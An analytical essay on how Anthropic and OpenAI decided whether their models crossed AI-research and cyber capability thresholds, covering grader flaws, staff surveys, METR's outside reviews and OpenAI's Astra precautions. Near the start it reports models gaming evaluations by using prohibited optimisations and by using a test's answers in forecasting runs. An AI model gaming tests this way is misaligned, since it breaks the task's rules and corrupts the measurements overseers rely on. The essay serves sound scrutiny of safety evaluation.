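A test that measures speed avoids a common cause of false failures because it won't reject working code for using an unexpected function name. But a model can still cheat on it. Two versions of the kernel task prohibited certain optimisations, but the grader did not reject code that used them. Anthropic's scaffold repeatedly encouraged the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to use the prohibited optimisations. Anthropic dropped both versions because the scores partly measured the model's willingness to break the rules.

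Two of Sonnet 4.6's runs on a forecasting task seemed to cross the task's threshold. Anthropic read the runs and found that the model had used the test's answers while training or choosing its forecasting program, so it rightly treated both results as invalid. But an evaluator who reads only the runs that cross a threshold will miss false failures, runs that should have crossed it but didn't.

The setup can also make a model look weaker than it is. On Suite 2, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic thought part of the gap might be due to prompts it had tuned for Sonnet 3.7. Four months later, it reported Sonnet 4's score on the suite as 0.403. Opus 4.5 crossed the 0.6 mark by 0.004, about a tenth of the difference between Sonnet 4's two scores.

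Anthropic defended its decision that Opus 4.5 was below AI R&D-4 partly by saying that the model had "just barely" reached the marks. This argument is weak because Anthropic had chosen 0.6 so that a score below it would rule out the threshold, and a score slightly above 0.6 doesn't do so. "Just barely" also describes only some of the results. On the kernel task, the model's best result was two and a half times the mark. On a task about training a small language model, its speed-up was 16.5×, against a mark of 4×.

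Anthropic's better argument was that the test tasks were short and well defined, while a junior researcher has to keep a project going for weeks, work with colleagues, and notice when the plan is wrong. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 would struggle with all three. None of its automated tests measured these abilities, so the judgement depended on people who had used the model.

### Asking the staff

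To assess Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and engineering work. Nine said it at least doubled their productivity. Two described it, with significant caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. None of the 18 thought it had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

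Under Anthropic's rule, the survey would count towards ruling out the threshold if both fewer than half of the 18 participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. As many as eight participants could therefore have said the model could do the whole job without breaking the first condition. The median participant reported a 100% improvement, or 2×, which met the second condition, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, so the survey would have failed if Anthropic had used the mean.

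Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised this evidence soon after the release. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. His confidence came partly from METR's time horizon results and from assuming the model was not a big jump from earlier ones. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

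Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to build tasks that take a person a week or two, publish the exact survey questions, give participants more than a week or two with the model, and lower the survey's cutoff. He held Anthropic partly responsible for the weak evidence, but thought that the problem was hard and that Anthropic was probably doing better than other companies.

His criticism of the rule is convincing even though no participant answered yes. A developer should set a rule that makes it act on worrying answers, and under this one it would have ignored many of them. The earlier surveys were weaker still, because if none of four people think that a model can do the job, up to about half of all staff could think so, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would not remove errors that the participants share. They all worked for the company whose product they were judging, and two hours is a short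 time to judge whether a model could work for weeks.

Anthropic used the same kind of evidence for its next model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of the automated tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections but that its process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for a later model.

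Anthropic partly answered these concerns by making the decision matter less. In the Opus 4.5 card, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. AI R&D-4 required an argument about misaligned goals, which such a report would provide, and security that Anthropic already had. When it released Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic said it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It maintained that the model was below AI R&D-4 but applied the threshold's safeguards.

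This is a sensible use of the F/(F + M) rule, since writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a crossing. But developers still need to measure capability. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic gave only a short analysis, which relied partly on the model being generally less capable than Opus 4.6. However, Sonnet 4.6 had slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on the hard subset, so errors in the tests could still affect the argument for its safety.

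### Measuring the speed of research

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic used its current threshold for AI research, under which doubling the pace of progress can count as a crossing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed a significant speed-up from AI in the public version, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

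In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic missed a crossing in August, though the mistake did little harm if both were right that the risk was low. The dispute was over the speed of research, so it does not show that faulty coding tests led to a wrong decision.

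Anthropic still placed itself below the threshold in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. It judged the model "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It said external testing was consistent with this.

Six weeks later METR published an 11-week investigation conducted inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

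The measurement had the same problem as the hard subset, with an estimate just below the mark and an interval that extended well to both sides. The estimate also depended on which models were counted. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A developer that counts only released models may underestimate how fast it is progressing, because it uses its strongest models internally first.

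Grading errors also affect measurements of the pace of progress. METR's figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If a benchmark's errors are the same for every model, they may have little effect on the measured rate of improvement, but errors that vary between models will distort it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, looking up fixes more than doubled the apparent lead of Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6. False failures near the top of a benchmark instead limit the best models' scores, which makes progress look slower.

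In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress had not sped up nearly that much. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some may arise because researchers who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish. The 12× average is also far above the 3× limit in Anthropic's earlier surveys, although that limit applied to the median.

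Outsiders can check little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

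Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. His worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but because of the redactions the public has to rely on a few reviewers chosen by the company.

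Within days, Anthropic changed its position. In its stock-market filing of 10 November, which Zinner describes, it declared that the threshold had been met. The day before the filing, it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company later postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no safety incident or specific concern had prompted it.

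### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar problem in cybersecurity and acted before it knew whether its model had crossed the threshold. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

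OpenAI had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. While testing continued, it took several steps:

- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- It moved towards isolated test environments, with limits on the model's network access and tools and stronger protection for its weights.
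- It monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation, with systems that read the model's reasoning and could trigger a security response.
- It planned further tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and security advice for outside testers.

OpenAI's framework requires a full halt in development at Critical, but OpenAI continued the work that met the new requirements, so it would lose less if the alarm was false. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that the model had reached Critical, its first model to do so in cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release, giving only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

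The early steps covered the 25 days between the two announcements. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff would have used a Critical model during that time under controls meant for a less capable one. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

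The August announcement also reported "significant advancements in agentic coding" but no finding on self-improvement, a category in which OpenAI's public case is weaker. METR placed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical without a reliable measurement of its time horizon.

Critics of OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement argue that it would take effect too late, because its lagging indicator is met only after the faster pace has lasted several months. If each generation of models takes four weeks and "several" means three months, OpenAI could produce about three generations before it had to halt. Each would be as large a step as the one from o1 to o3, and the later models might be doing much of the research themselves.

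OpenAI's framework partly addresses this, because a superhuman research-scientist agent would also count as Critical, with no waiting period. But OpenAI would need a way to recognise such an agent, and Anthropic's experience suggests that short coding and research tasks stop being informative well before that point. The problem may soon become a practical one, since OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

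The same critics object that OpenAI certifies its own compliance. Outside reviewers can make a difference. METR, for example, disclosed that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had publicly said they had not crossed. METR has evaluated OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic can act earlier under its policy because it only has to "expect" a doubled pace. It used that wording in November to declare its threshold met while METR's central estimate was still slightly below 2. OpenAI could make a similar change by applying its "cannot rule out" standard for cybersecurity to self-improvement. It would then have to take precautions once its tests could no longer show that a model was safely below Critical.
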